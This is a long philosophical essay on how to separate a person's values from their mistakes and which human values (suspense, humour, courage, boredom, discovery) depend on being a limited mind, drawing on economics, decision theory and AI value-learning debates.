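Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which the same action could come from different values. Alice has a full house, which only one possible hand of Bob's would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants money, she should call when she expects to win. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, she should call when she expects to lose. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob and have concluded from his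 confidence that he has the better hand.

If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half. Another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below half. Both versions make the same move here, but the goal of the first is to win and the goal of the second is to lose. This inference works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is in fact her chance of winning. Programmers usually label quantities accurately, but neurons have no labels, so someone would have to work out which activity is wanting and which is expecting.

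That may be possible in Alice's case. If her brain activity followed the cards closely and did not respond to Bob's face, that would be good evidence that she wanted the money. It is harder to see what a scan could reveal about the mystery reader. It might show that she wrongly believed the vicar was guilty and felt great pleasure on learning it was the doctor. It would not show whether the false belief was an error that happened to end pleasantly or part of what she wanted.

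### Three versions of the same bias

People nevertheless judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not learned from observation, about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. The online essay *Normative assumptions* illustrates them with three versions of an anchoring experiment.

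In the standard version, people hear a random number and then say how much they would pay for a product. Those who heard a high number offer more. In the second version, the seller either insults or compliments them first. In the third, they also know that the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world. The last two versions are thought experiments, but people would probably pay less to a seller who had insulted them. In every version, something other than the product changes the price people offer. Yet the essay calls the response to the random number a bias and the response to the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between.

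Logic alone can't justify these verdicts, because a person could have coherent preferences that distinguish between a teapot bought after hearing the number 90 and the same teapot bought after hearing the number 10. Pride and reputation differ from random numbers in that they have a place in the stories people tell about themselves. According to the essay, rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter. Broome's rule about when two outcomes differ also needs such a theory. Expressions of regret can help supply one, since a man who says he knew at the time that he was making the wrong decision is inviting others to treat it as a mistake.

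A commenter on the essay pointed out that even a money pump doesn't by itself prove that someone is irrational. Someone who enjoys choosing in circles and pays for each round is buying entertainment, and someone who loved being anchored might reasonably pay extra for it. Calling these people irrational assumes that humans don't care about such things. That assumption is hard to square with the reader of mysteries, who pays to have an author fix her attention on the wrong suspect. Her friends accept this as a pleasure because they have felt it themselves, but an ideal agent that had never been fooled would have to take their word for it.

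Normative assumptions therefore do separate a person's values from their mistakes, but they rely on opinions about what is worth caring about. *Normative assumptions* concedes that these opinions conflict within a single person and vary between cultures. An agent that used them would not be discovering a boundary that existed before anyone had opinions about it.

### The inner rational agent

Economists also have a practical reason to tell values from mistakes. They traditionally measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer, but people's preferences can depend on irrelevant details. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same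 things. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often when they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Infante and colleagues agree that something about these patterns is irrational, but they ask which choice is the mistake. The mug might be worth $3 or $7 to a student, and a worker might be right to want the apple or the Mars bar.

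Many behavioural economists treat inconsistencies in a person's choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this approach preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Someone with all four would be very close to a perfectly rational agent.

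Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a procedure for separating a person's values from their mistakes. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers to a survey about medical risks contradict one another. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, with one component for how the patient distorts probabilities and another for how much more the patient weighs losses than gains. She then sets both components to what expected utility theory requires and calculates what the patient would choose.

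Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained the agent inside, though psychologists can explain the shell. If preferences followed something objective, such as price, we would expect them to be consistent once the errors were removed. But the purifiers want to make people better off as those people themselves judge it, so the consistency must come from some way of reasoning available to the person. The purifiers do not say what it is.

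Infante and colleagues test the assumption by imagining Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM supercomputer, Gandhi's self-control and every piece of information ever published. They ask whether the cream cake's position on the counter would still affect how likely he is to take it.

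Preference purification has to separate Joe's values from his mistakes, but it is hard to say which mistakes SuperReasoner would avoid. Joe takes the cake at the front because he sees it and wants it, not because he believes its position makes it better for him. SuperReasoner knows everything about cream and arteries, but he also sees the cake and may like it as much as Joe does. He could notice that the display is influencing him and try to discount it. But knowing that he would have taken the fruit if it had been in front doesn't tell him what to have for lunch. Self-control would help only if he had already decided on the fruit. Infante and colleagues conclude that blaming such choices on faulty reasoning is fundamentally misconceived.

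Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned the claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of trying to satisfy them. He also distinguished his own view from that of the behavioural economists. In an earlier book he had defined a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant to the value of the options. Such a ranking is a judgement, and a person can judge wrongly without having a wiser self inside who knows better. He thought that satisfying preferences, even purified ones, is usually good evidence that a person is well off, but is not what being well off consists in.

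This is a reasonable account of someone who has overlooked or misunderstood something, but it is less helpful in the cafeteria case, where SuperReasoner has overlooked nothing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that Hausman's response itself implicitly relies on an inner rational agent.

### Correct preferences that nobody has yet

Later defenders stopped looking for preferences already inside the person. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, separates procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without assuming inner agents. Similarly, an accountant whose books don't balance can call them wrong without assuming that a correct set exists elsewhere, though she still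 needs to know which entry to change.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that there is often no answer to that question. Thoma also takes purified preferences to be those a person ought to have, given her desires and commitments, and grants for the sake of argument that they ought to satisfy expected utility theory. One of her examples is a choice between three flats at the same rent:

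| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

A tenant compares three flats, C, D and E, two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more of three criteria: size, commute and nature. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences run in a circle. She can correct this by reversing any one preference, but each correction puts a different flat first. If she reverses her preference for C over E, her ranking becomes E, D, C. If she reverses E over D, it becomes D, C, E, and if she reverses D over C, it becomes C, E, D.

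She may never have decided how many minutes on the train a nearby wood is worth. Until she does, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her, though an ideal agent might say that one of these corrections reflects what she really wants. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that some particular set of precise preferences measures a person's welfare just because that person ought to have precise preferences.

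Vague desires cause similar trouble. Suppose the tenant wants a tasteful flat and finds one full of ornate golden fittings. Replacing a single door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so she is indifferent at every step. But after enough replacements, she clearly prefers the result. To make her preferences transitive, she would have to draw a sharp boundary at some door handle, and her taste doesn't determine which one. More information or intelligence might not help, because her difficulty doesn't come from a lack of either.

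Thoma's argument allows for ordinary mistakes. The customer on the expensive tariff has a definite preference for paying less and has failed to act on it. One can also avoid the fallacy by making weaker claims about what people prefer. Bernheim and Rangel propose to discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention or their ability to process information, and to rank two options only if the remaining choices agree. Like the set of utility functions for the diner who can't rank pie and sorbet, this leaves some questions open. An ideal agent could follow such a rule without inventing preferences for anyone, but it could offer the tenant little guidance, and it would still have to decide what counts as impairment. For example, a good mystery writer deliberately misdirects readers' attention, but readers enjoy this and would not want their choice to keep reading discarded.

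### Making the best of a limited mind

Purifiers may be in difficulty because they compare people with an agent that can think for nothing. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman are among the cognitive scientists who have developed a more modest standard called resource rationality, under which a person reasons well if she makes the best use of the time and brainpower she has. If m is a method of deciding, she should choose the one that maximises

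$$E[U(m)] - C(m)$$

where the first term is the expected value of the decisions the method leads to and C(m) is the cost of using it.

Suppose comparing every energy tariff takes three hours and saves a customer 20 pounds on average, while a quick look at a few takes ten minutes and saves her 12 pounds. If she values her time at 6 pounds an hour, the full comparison is worth a net 20 − 18 = 2 pounds and the quick look 12 − 1 = 11 pounds. She should take the quick look, even though she will often miss the cheapest tariff. By this standard, some of the customers who seemed to be making a clear mistake were choosing sensibly.

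This kind of idealisation keeps much more of the person. The reader of mysteries could perhaps have caught the doctor by drawing up a timetable of everyone's movements, but that would have taken more effort than an evening's reading is worth, so she can be fooled without having reasoned badly. The tenant who counts advantages has at least chosen a quick method, which an agent with unlimited time would have no excuse for using.

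But how much a person minds thinking depends on what she values, so the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found returns. A customer who never looks at tariffs might dislike the task so much that she would rather lose 12 pounds than spend ten minutes on it, in which case she is reasoning perfectly. If she doesn't mind the task, she is being careless. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge how well she uses her resources without first knowing what she wants.

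Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that we can identify a person's goals by asking what human reasoning evolved to do. They think it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, even if many biases were the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They also object that this approach assumes humans aim roughly at reproductive success, which they certainly don't. If they did, using contraception would be a mistake.

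It is also unclear which limits to hold fixed. Read and van Leeuwen's workers could have chosen their snacks after lunch, and the tenant could make a spreadsheet. Each new tool makes thinking easier, so more of what people do counts as an error. If thinking took no time or effort, the standard would again be an agent with unlimited time and memory, and the reader who fails to suspect the doctor would be reasoning badly. Resource rationality can excuse her failure while thinking takes time and effort, but it gives her no reason to refuse if someone offers to remove those limits.

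## Values that depend on being limited

What the mystery reader would lose without her limits depends on how they are connected to the things she values. A limit may have caused people to value something, as scarcity probably did with sweet food. It may also be part of the thing itself, since nobody can discover what she already knows or show courage without danger. Or it may take a limited mind to appreciate the thing, as it might take someone who has been fooled to see the appeal of a whodunit.

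A value is limit-dependent if only a bounded agent can realise or appreciate it. A value that arose because of a limit need not be limit-dependent. A sailor who learned to love the stars because he needed them to navigate can still love them after he buys a satellite receiver. It also matters which limit a value depends on, because the ideal agent, as defined, can still be mortal, weak or physically injured.

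### Suspense, jokes and modesty

An agent that knows every ending can feel suspense only if Carroll is right that imagining an open outcome is enough. Even without feeling suspense, it could recognise a suspenseful film, presumably by calculating which scenes will grip an audience, much as a deaf engineer can calculate which concert halls will sound good. That may not amount to appreciating suspense, since most people would say that the engineer knows a lot about good sound but has never enjoyed it.

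Humour may depend on limits more deeply. In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue that amusement is the brain's reward for catching a false assumption it had made without noticing. People don't have time to check everything, so they jump to conclusions and need some incentive to go back and correct them. In one joke, two fish are in a tank and one asks the other how to drive it. The listener had assumed the tank was an aquarium. An agent with faultless inference would have given a small probability to a military tank from the start, so the question might surprise it, but it would have no mistake to catch. On this theory, humour exists because of a human limit, and that limit is part of how every joke works. Thomas Hobbes thought instead that people laugh when they suddenly feel superior to someone. If he was right, an ideal agent could still find humans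 funny.

Modesty depends on being limited only if the philosopher Julia Driver's analysis of it is correct. In "The Virtues of Ignorance" (1989), she argued that a modest person underestimates her own worth to some extent. That would explain why it sounds odd to say "I am modest", since a person who knew how good she was would not be modest. It would also mean that an agent with full information can't be modest. Sherlock Holmes tells Watson that modesty is not a virtue, because a logician should see everything exactly as it is, himself included. Owen Flanagan replied to Driver that a modest person only has to avoid overestimating herself, and G. F. Schueler replied that she doesn't much care whether her accomplishments impress people. An omniscient agent could meet either condition. Driver thinks modesty is good because it reduces the envy and ranking that make people hard to live with, so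 agents without envy might have no use for it.

### Effort and games

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product, and she counts a process as difficult if it requires enough effort from the person doing it. Crossing a room can therefore be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. Andrew Wiles worked for years to prove Fermat's last theorem, but an agent that saw every consequence of the axioms at once could write down the same proof with little effort, so the proof would not be an achievement for it. Physical tasks, such as carrying a piano upstairs, might still be difficult for such an agent.

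A perfectly rational agent might make things hard for itself on purpose, as people do when they play games. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts the rule that she must use clubs because there is no golf without it. Suits imagined a Utopia in which machines supply everything and have answered every scientific question. One inhabitant, John Striver, builds houses by hand anyway, and another, William Seeker, investigates problems whose solutions he could look up. Suits says both are playing games, and he thinks games are what would remain worth doing once nothing else needed doing.

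Seeker's game works because the answers are in the computers and not in his head. He can follow a rule against looking them up, as a crossword solver avoids looking at the solutions. An agent with full information could follow a rule against saying the answers, but it would already know them. Two ideal agents would know the result of a chess game before the first move. They could still race each other up a mountain, though they would know who was going to win. *High Challenge*, an online essay summarised in *Rationality Reading Group*, says that life needs games that are fun to play and not just fun to win, and that values can legitimately concern the process as well as the result. A utility function can assign value to both, but an ideal agent would already know the answers to most of the problems that matter to a thinker.

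### Virtues for which the gods have no use

Aristotle considered a similar question in the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that the gods have no occasion for justice, because it is absurd to picture them signing contracts and returning deposits. They face no dangers, so they have no use for courage. They have nobody to give money to, and praising them for controlling bad appetites would be tasteless, because they don't have any. He did not think the gods were missing anything. He concluded that they spend their time contemplating, and that the happiest human life is the one most like theirs.

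The ideal agent is less secure than these gods. In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates compares a soldier who has worked out that he has more troops and the better position with an opposing soldier who stays at his post without either advantage. Laches judges the second man braver. Full information removes the courage of taking risks, because an ideal agent that knows an arrow will miss needs no courage to stand still. The agent can still show courage by making sacrifices. If it knows that the arrow will kill it and stays to shield someone else, it seems as brave as anyone could be, unless courage also requires fear.

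Martha Nussbaum drew a different lesson from the gods in her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990). She begins with Odysseus, whom the goddess Calypso offers an ageless and immortal life with her. He chooses to go home to a wife who will grow old. One can set out the core of her argument as follows:

1. Many of the things people admire, such as courage, generosity, athletic excellence and some forms of love, are ways of acting well in response to need, danger and the possibility of loss.
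2. A being without those needs and dangers would have no occasion for them.
3. So a person who became such a being would not get more of what she now values. She would move to another kind of life in which much of it has no place.

Nussbaum distinguishes leaving human life behind from trying to do better within it, and she recommends the second. She does not conclude that people should stop fighting hunger and disease.

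A critic can accept all three steps and still deny that they give anyone a reason to keep her limits. People admire firefighters, but nobody should start a fire so that a firefighter can be brave. If courage is a remedy for danger, a world without danger doesn't need it. This argument is convincing for firefighting but less convincing for mountain climbing. A climber who wants to reach the summit would be annoyed if someone flattened the mountain to make it easier for her. One can test any limit-dependent value by asking whether the person who holds it would accept the removal of the obstacle. The people in the burning house would accept it, but the mystery reader would not, because she bought the book for the puzzle.

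### Running out of things to want

Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her. In the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams argues that her boredom was no accident of temperament:

1. What gives a person reason to go on living is a desire that doesn't merely assume she will be alive anyway. Wanting to finish a novel can be such a desire. Williams calls these desires categorical.
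2. An endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it would still be her and if it would serve the aims she has now.
3. If her character stays the same, sooner or later everything that could happen to someone of that character, and matter to her, will have happened.
4. If her character changes enough to supply new desires, the later life no longer serves her present aims.
5. So an endless life would not be worth wanting.

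John Martin Fischer attacked the third step in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He argued that some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing a mountain once to prove that one can, but others are repeatable, including good food, music and sex, if they are varied and suitably spaced. This is plausible for humans, but perhaps partly because they forget. Someone who rereads a mystery after ten years can be fooled again because she has forgotten who the culprit was, which can't happen to an agent with unlimited memory.

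Williams's argument can apply to an ideal agent even if it does not live for ever. Makropulos took three centuries to run out of new experiences, but an agent with full information would have nothing to find out from the start. One could design the agent never to feel bored, but Williams anticipated this reply. He observed that noticing too little can make a person bored, but can also keep her from being bored. If he is right, an agent that happily repeats itself for ever could be missing something about its life, though this assumes that something is wrong with the repetition besides people's dislike of it.

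### Boredom as a value

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. He means a selective kind of boredom. Nobody wants to tire of breathing, or of changing their mind when the evidence changes, but playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever is supposed to be boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different shade each time. People want novelty at a level somewhere between breathing and thinking. Roughly, they want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new.

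Knowing too much about oneself could spoil this. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys its games because each one is different. Once it can watch its own program, it sees the same routine score positions, sort moves and look one step further ahead, over and over. He doesn't expect people who come to understand intelligence to get bored in this way, and he thinks a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its own workings from boredom. Still, an agent with full information would always have that view of itself.

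Yudkowsky's main claim in the essay is that a rational agent need not get bored, even though any agent has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it has found and exploring for better ones. Boredom may have evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake, and this want is not the most efficient way to explore. He contrasts people with an imagined agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. That agent would begin by searching hard for good methods. As further searching became less useful, it would spend more of its time making paperclips by the best method it knew, always in the same way.

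A small example shows how quickly ideal exploration can end. Suppose that a known option pays 0.6 a round. An untried option pays 0.9 every round with probability 0.3, and otherwise 0.2 every round. One try shows which. The first try is worth

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

which is 0.19 less than the known option. After that the agent picks whichever option has turned out better, so each later round is worth

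$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.69$$

which is 0.09 more than the known option. With n rounds left, trying pays if

$$0.41 + 0.69(n-1) > 0.6n$$

or n > 3.1. With three rounds left the agent expects 1.79 from trying and 1.80 from staying put, so it stays. With four it expects 2.48 against 2.40, so it tries. With a hundred rounds left it makes one try and then repeats one option 99 times. It has no reason ever to look again. If it had full information from the start, it wouldn't make even the one try.

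Yudkowsky imagines aliens like this, who spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have found, perhaps while machines search for a better one. The aliens would not be making a mistake by their own standards, but humans would find their civilisation hardly worth visiting.

The economist Robin Hanson suspected that this was Yudkowsky's own concept of boredom, not the human one. Plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. They may buy a new car every year, but for status, not to learn anything from it. Another commenter mentioned people who play Mario Kart thousands of times. Defenders of the essay answered that such lives contain more variety than an outsider sees, and that a devoted player may notice finer details in each race. Someone then objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, the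 word no longer has its usual meaning. Hanson seems right about how much novelty people want, but his point doesn't refute the claim that they want some of it for its own sake. Even the Mario Kart players would probably object to repeating a single race for ever.

### Boredom as a tool

Another critic of the essay thought that boredom is useful to any optimiser. In his view, Yudkowsky's paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has run out of things to explore. Boredom keeps people from going over the same ground, and an agent in a largely unexplored space has to avoid that too.

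Psychologists have evidence that human boredom does this job. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* reports three experiments that varied how much information people could get from what was in front of them. They felt more bored when there was little useful information, and those who were more bored explored more. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom tracks the value of exploring. In their model an agent adds to the expected reward of each option a bonus for what it might learn. One rule of thumb for the bonus is

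$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where n is the number of choices the agent has made so far and nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen option i. The bonus grows slowly for whatever the agent neglects, and shrinks for whatever it keeps doing.

In the example above, the rule behaves much more like a bored human than the ideal agent does. Suppose an agent has chosen the 0.6 option 99 times and the other option once, receiving 0.2. The familiar option now scores 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and the poor one scores 0.2 + 3.03 = 3.23, so the rule sends the agent back to the poor one. This loses 0.4 in payoff if payoffs never change and one try reveals them, but the rule is meant for agents that don't know that. A diner who had one bad meal at a restaurant in 2015 might sensibly go back, because it was only one meal and the chef may have left.

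So the critic is right that a bounded agent in a large and uncertain world has use for something like boredom, though only while there is more to learn. Yudkowsky later answered that the problem of when to explore has an ideal solution, and that it leads to a future humans would find boring and worthless. The critic complained that he had given hardly any argument. The example provides part of one, since its agent explores exactly as much as it should and then never does anything new. It does not show how long exploration would last in a universe with far more than two options, which could be a very long time. But a curious person would be sorry to finish exploring, whereas an agent that explores only for the results would be glad.

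### Whether competition leads to play and curiosity

Agents might keep values like ours for as long as they had to compete. Beren Millidge (2026) makes this case in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk about a future with many AI systems, none of which can dominate the rest. He argues that human values are not arbitrary, because play and curiosity make animals explore, affection helps them cooperate, and anger and envy make them punish cheats. Competition produced these drives in humans and, in simpler forms, in other mammals, so it might produce them again.

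Millidge regards moral values as rules of thumb for the game theory of cooperation, and one of his conditions for them, limited computing power, rules out the ideal agent. People follow "thou shalt not steal" because they can't work out, for each theft, whether they would get away with it. An agent with enough computing power could. It might calculate that it should never steal, and its society might look civilised, but in his view it would no longer have values in the moral philosopher's sense. If he is right, much of morality depends on agents being too limited to do these calculations.

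That conclusion assumes that values are shortcuts, which some participants in the online discussion of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* did not accept. One distinguished habits that serve a goal from things people want for their own sake. As a child he had a habit of asking his parents to drive him places, and he dropped it as soon as it stopped helping. He thought friendship was different, because someone who will betray an ally as soon as the alliance stops being useful was never a friend, whether he acted from habit or calculation. He also thought that a sufficiently strategic AI would not need curiosity or play, since it could work out when exploring was worthwhile and explore for that reason. Another participant could imagine an economy of machines with something like trust, affection and play, but saw no reason to expect it to include humans or any machine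 with experiences. He compared it to a world containing only corporations, which could keep agreements and guard their reputations but would still be dead.

The participants in this exchange don't dispute that a rule of thumb can become something a person wants for its own sake, as a drive to seek information may have become curiosity. They disagree about whether the resulting value was ever more than the rule. If Millidge's account explains only where values came from, an ideal agent could drop the rules that save calculation and keep the friendships. To show that it couldn't, Millidge would have to show that friendship is also only a shortcut, and competition between limited creatures is not evidence of that.

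### A utility function that likes variety

An agent could also simply want variety. In the forum debates, one participant doubted that perfectly rational agents would. He said that companies resemble maximisers more than humans do, and that most make a narrow range of products. He asked whether anyone could imagine a society of rational maximisers who play World of Warcraft and save frogs from cars. Others answered that a company specialises to trade for everything else, and that a dinner of many good dishes can be worth more than any amount of one's favourite ice cream.

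The defenders of the dinner are right about the mathematics. Suppose that an agent has two games, worth 10 and 9 the first time, and that each loses a fifth of its value whenever the agent plays it. Over four evenings, playing only the better game gives

$$10 + 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 = 29.52$$

and alternating gives

$$10 + 9 + 8 + 7.2 = 34.2$$

so a perfectly rational agent with these utilities alternates. Its outcomes have to include which games it has played before, but finer descriptions of outcomes are standard practice. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested the same for strawberries, which may give less pleasure each time. One should assign the utility to a whole history, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday.

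The dispute between Williams and Fischer can be described with the same numbers. If the losses are permanent, the better game yields at most 50 in total and the other at most 45, so an immortal with only these two games would get less than 95 from all of eternity. If a night's rest restores a game completely, alternating yields 9.5 an evening for ever. Williams has to deny that anything important recovers in this way, though another commenter thought that interest in strawberries does.

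The function doesn't define when two evenings count as the same. If a new shade of pixel counts as a new game, the agent can play the better game four times in four colours and get a total of 40. To prevent this, someone has to specify which differences matter, which human players already know because they can feel when a game has become stale. The function also leaves out why repetition is worse. A player tires of a puzzle because she has seen how it works, while the agent rotates its games because the function assigns the second play a value of 8.

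### Interest as progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed an explanation of why repetition is dull. According to Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, data is interesting to an observer with limited computing power while the observer is learning to compress it better, meaning to describe it in fewer bits. If C(t) is the number of bits the observer needs for the data at time t, its interest at that time is

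$$I(t) = C(t-1) - C(t)$$

Suppose a student sees a thousand digits that look random. Recording a random digit takes about 3.32 bits, so she needs roughly 3,320 bits for all of them. Then she realises that they are the decimals of π, and a 300-bit program for computing π replaces the whole list. Her interest is the 3,020 bits she saves. The next day she still needs 300 bits, so her interest is zero. A thousand digits of real noise also hold no interest, because she needs 3,320 bits both before and after studying them. The formula explains why people dislike both what they know by heart and what they can't make sense of. Schmidhuber (2010) describes how to build agents on this principle. One component models everything the agent has observed, a second improves the model, and a third chooses actions predicted to bring further improvements, which count as reward.

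This is recognisably a human reason for wanting something new, unlike the falling numbers for the two games. But the formula gives zero for a mind with nothing to learn. An ideal agent would need 300 bits to describe the digits of π the first time and every time after that. Schmidhuber also says that data seems more beautiful to an observer the more simply she can describe it. If both claims are true, an ideal agent would see as much beauty in the world as anyone could but find none of it interesting.

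*When does competition lead to recognisable values* recounts Yudkowsky's objection that an agent that wanted compression progress for its own sake would not do science or make art. The agent would do best to set up other agents that encrypt an endless string of zeros and later reveal the key. A million encrypted zeros look like noise and take a million bits to record. Once the agent has the key, it can record them in a few hundred bits, then start again with a new key. Nobody would swap a career in physics for this, so compression progress can't be all that people want from discovery. The scheme is also odd behaviour for a powerful agent, because it works only if the agent lets others keep a secret from it.

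Another difficulty is that people still enjoy things they fully understand. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether a musician who has studied a Bach partita all his life loses interest because he can analyze it. If he doesn't, some of the pleasure in music doesn't depend on ignorance, and an agent that knew the partita perfectly might share it. The theory seems to fit puzzles and mysteries best, since people seldom want to solve the same one again soon.

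### Wanting it for someone else

All of these arguments are about what an ideal agent could enjoy. In the forum debates, Michael Vassar, who then ran an institute that studied advanced AI, pointed out that the agent need not enjoy these things itself. The sceptic had complained that an AI with human values would have to like fatty, sugary and salty food. Vassar replied that the AI should like humans to experience sugar, sex and bad arguments without liking them itself, much as a parent who reads a detective story aloud likes the child to be surprised.

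This reply deals with much of the problem. If a limit only caused humans to hold a value, the agent can promote that value like any other. If a limit is part of what humans value, as ignorance is part of discovery, the agent can let them stay ignorant. Even if only a limited mind can appreciate suspense by feeling it, the agent can learn from humans which films they find suspenseful. It is doubtful that the agent would then have translated the content of the value, because it wants humans to have suspense for their own good, while they want it because they enjoy not knowing what happens. But it would still act as they hope, and would choose films for them better than they could themselves.

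The sceptic said he was talking about AIs that have human values themselves, not one that serves humans, so Vassar's reply does not apply to such AIs. He also thought it wasteful to give people impulses and then make sure that acting on them achieves nothing, like building a car with extra controls that aren't connected to anything. Another participant asked what the car was supposed to do. Unconnected controls are bad design if the purpose is only to get somewhere, but they may be as reasonable as golf clubs if the purpose of a life includes the activity itself. Suits's Grasshopper shared the sceptic's worry when he described Utopia. He expected some people there to decide that lives spent on games were hardly worth living, and to persuade themselves that problems solved long ago needed solving again.

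How much a helper can do without undermining a value depends on the value. A mystery writer knows the culprit and arranges every clue, and the reader doesn't mind, so an ideal agent can easily provide suspense. A child who learns that her father has been losing at chess on purpose usually does mind, because she wanted to beat him and not just to feel that she had. The agent therefore has to stay out of the way if people are to achieve things. Courage is harder to allow, because if the agent makes sure that nobody can come to harm, people may feel brave but are mistaken about the danger. To let them be brave, it would have to withhold protection it could give and let some of them get hurt.

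Each of these cases involves somebody who can be surprised, struggle or be brave. A world of ideal agents has nobody like that, so what Vassar's reply implies there depends on exactly what the agents value. They might think that any limited minds that exist should have suspense and discovery. An agent with this value has no reason to object to a world without limited minds, just as someone who thinks every child should have a birthday party needn't think there should be more children. The philosopher Jan Narveson took a similar view of happiness in 1973, saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

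Alternatively, the agents might hold that it is good for suspense and discovery to exist. By their own standards, their world would then lack something, which gives them a reason to create limited minds or to limit their own for a while. An agent that limited itself would stop being ideal until it undid the change. Both plans carry the same risk, since a mind that can be fooled by a novel can also be fooled by a contract, and one capable of bravery can also be frightened. The agents would have to decide whether the pleasures of being limited are worth those harms, and they could not ask limited minds because none would exist yet.

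## Defining value by what an idealised self would want

The mystery reader, unlike the minds that ideal agents might create, already exists and can say what she wants. But people's wants often rest on false beliefs, so one might instead ask what she would want if she were better informed. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives three examples in which information changes what someone wants, apparently for the better. A thirsty man no longer wants his drink once he learns it is poison. A spectator no longer wants to see a man hanged once he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard is less keen after hearing that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

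Many philosophers have gone further and defined what is good by what someone would want after being idealised. Their definitions differ in whom they idealise, how, and which of the resulting attitudes they count.

### What a person would want if she knew more

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, started from Hobbes's suggestion that a man calls good whatever he desires. But a man may want champagne that is sure to disagree with him, or revenge when he would do better to make peace. It might help to ask what he would want if he foresaw the consequences and fully imagined them. Sidgwick saw a problem with this too, because some ways of living change what people want, and a man who lives as "a contented pig" may never regret it. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gives more ordinary examples, such as a choice between a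 life in the arts and a life in business, where people will come to value some of what they choose.

Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good on the whole as what he would want and pursue now if he correctly foresaw and vividly imagined the consequences of every option open to him. This definition uses only facts, actual or hypothetical. Sidgwick thought it acceptable but suspected that it left something out, because a calm desire for one's own good seems to have authority over a craving for champagne. He preferred to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only himself to consider. This gives the idealised person's desires authority, but nobody can work out what those desires are without first knowing what reason requires.

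In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. He held that a person's good is the plan of life she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and reflected carefully on what each plan would be like to carry out and which would best satisfy her deeper desires. Rawls did not limit what those desires could be for. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and accepted that if this is really his nature, his good lies in counting grass.

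Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) defines a desire as rational if it would survive what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate moments. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child might lose the aversion by dwelling on the many dogs that have not bitten him. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person, because Brandt wanted any change in desire to come from the facts alone. He also restricted those facts to what science and public evidence make available in the person's own day, so the person is well informed but far from omniscient.

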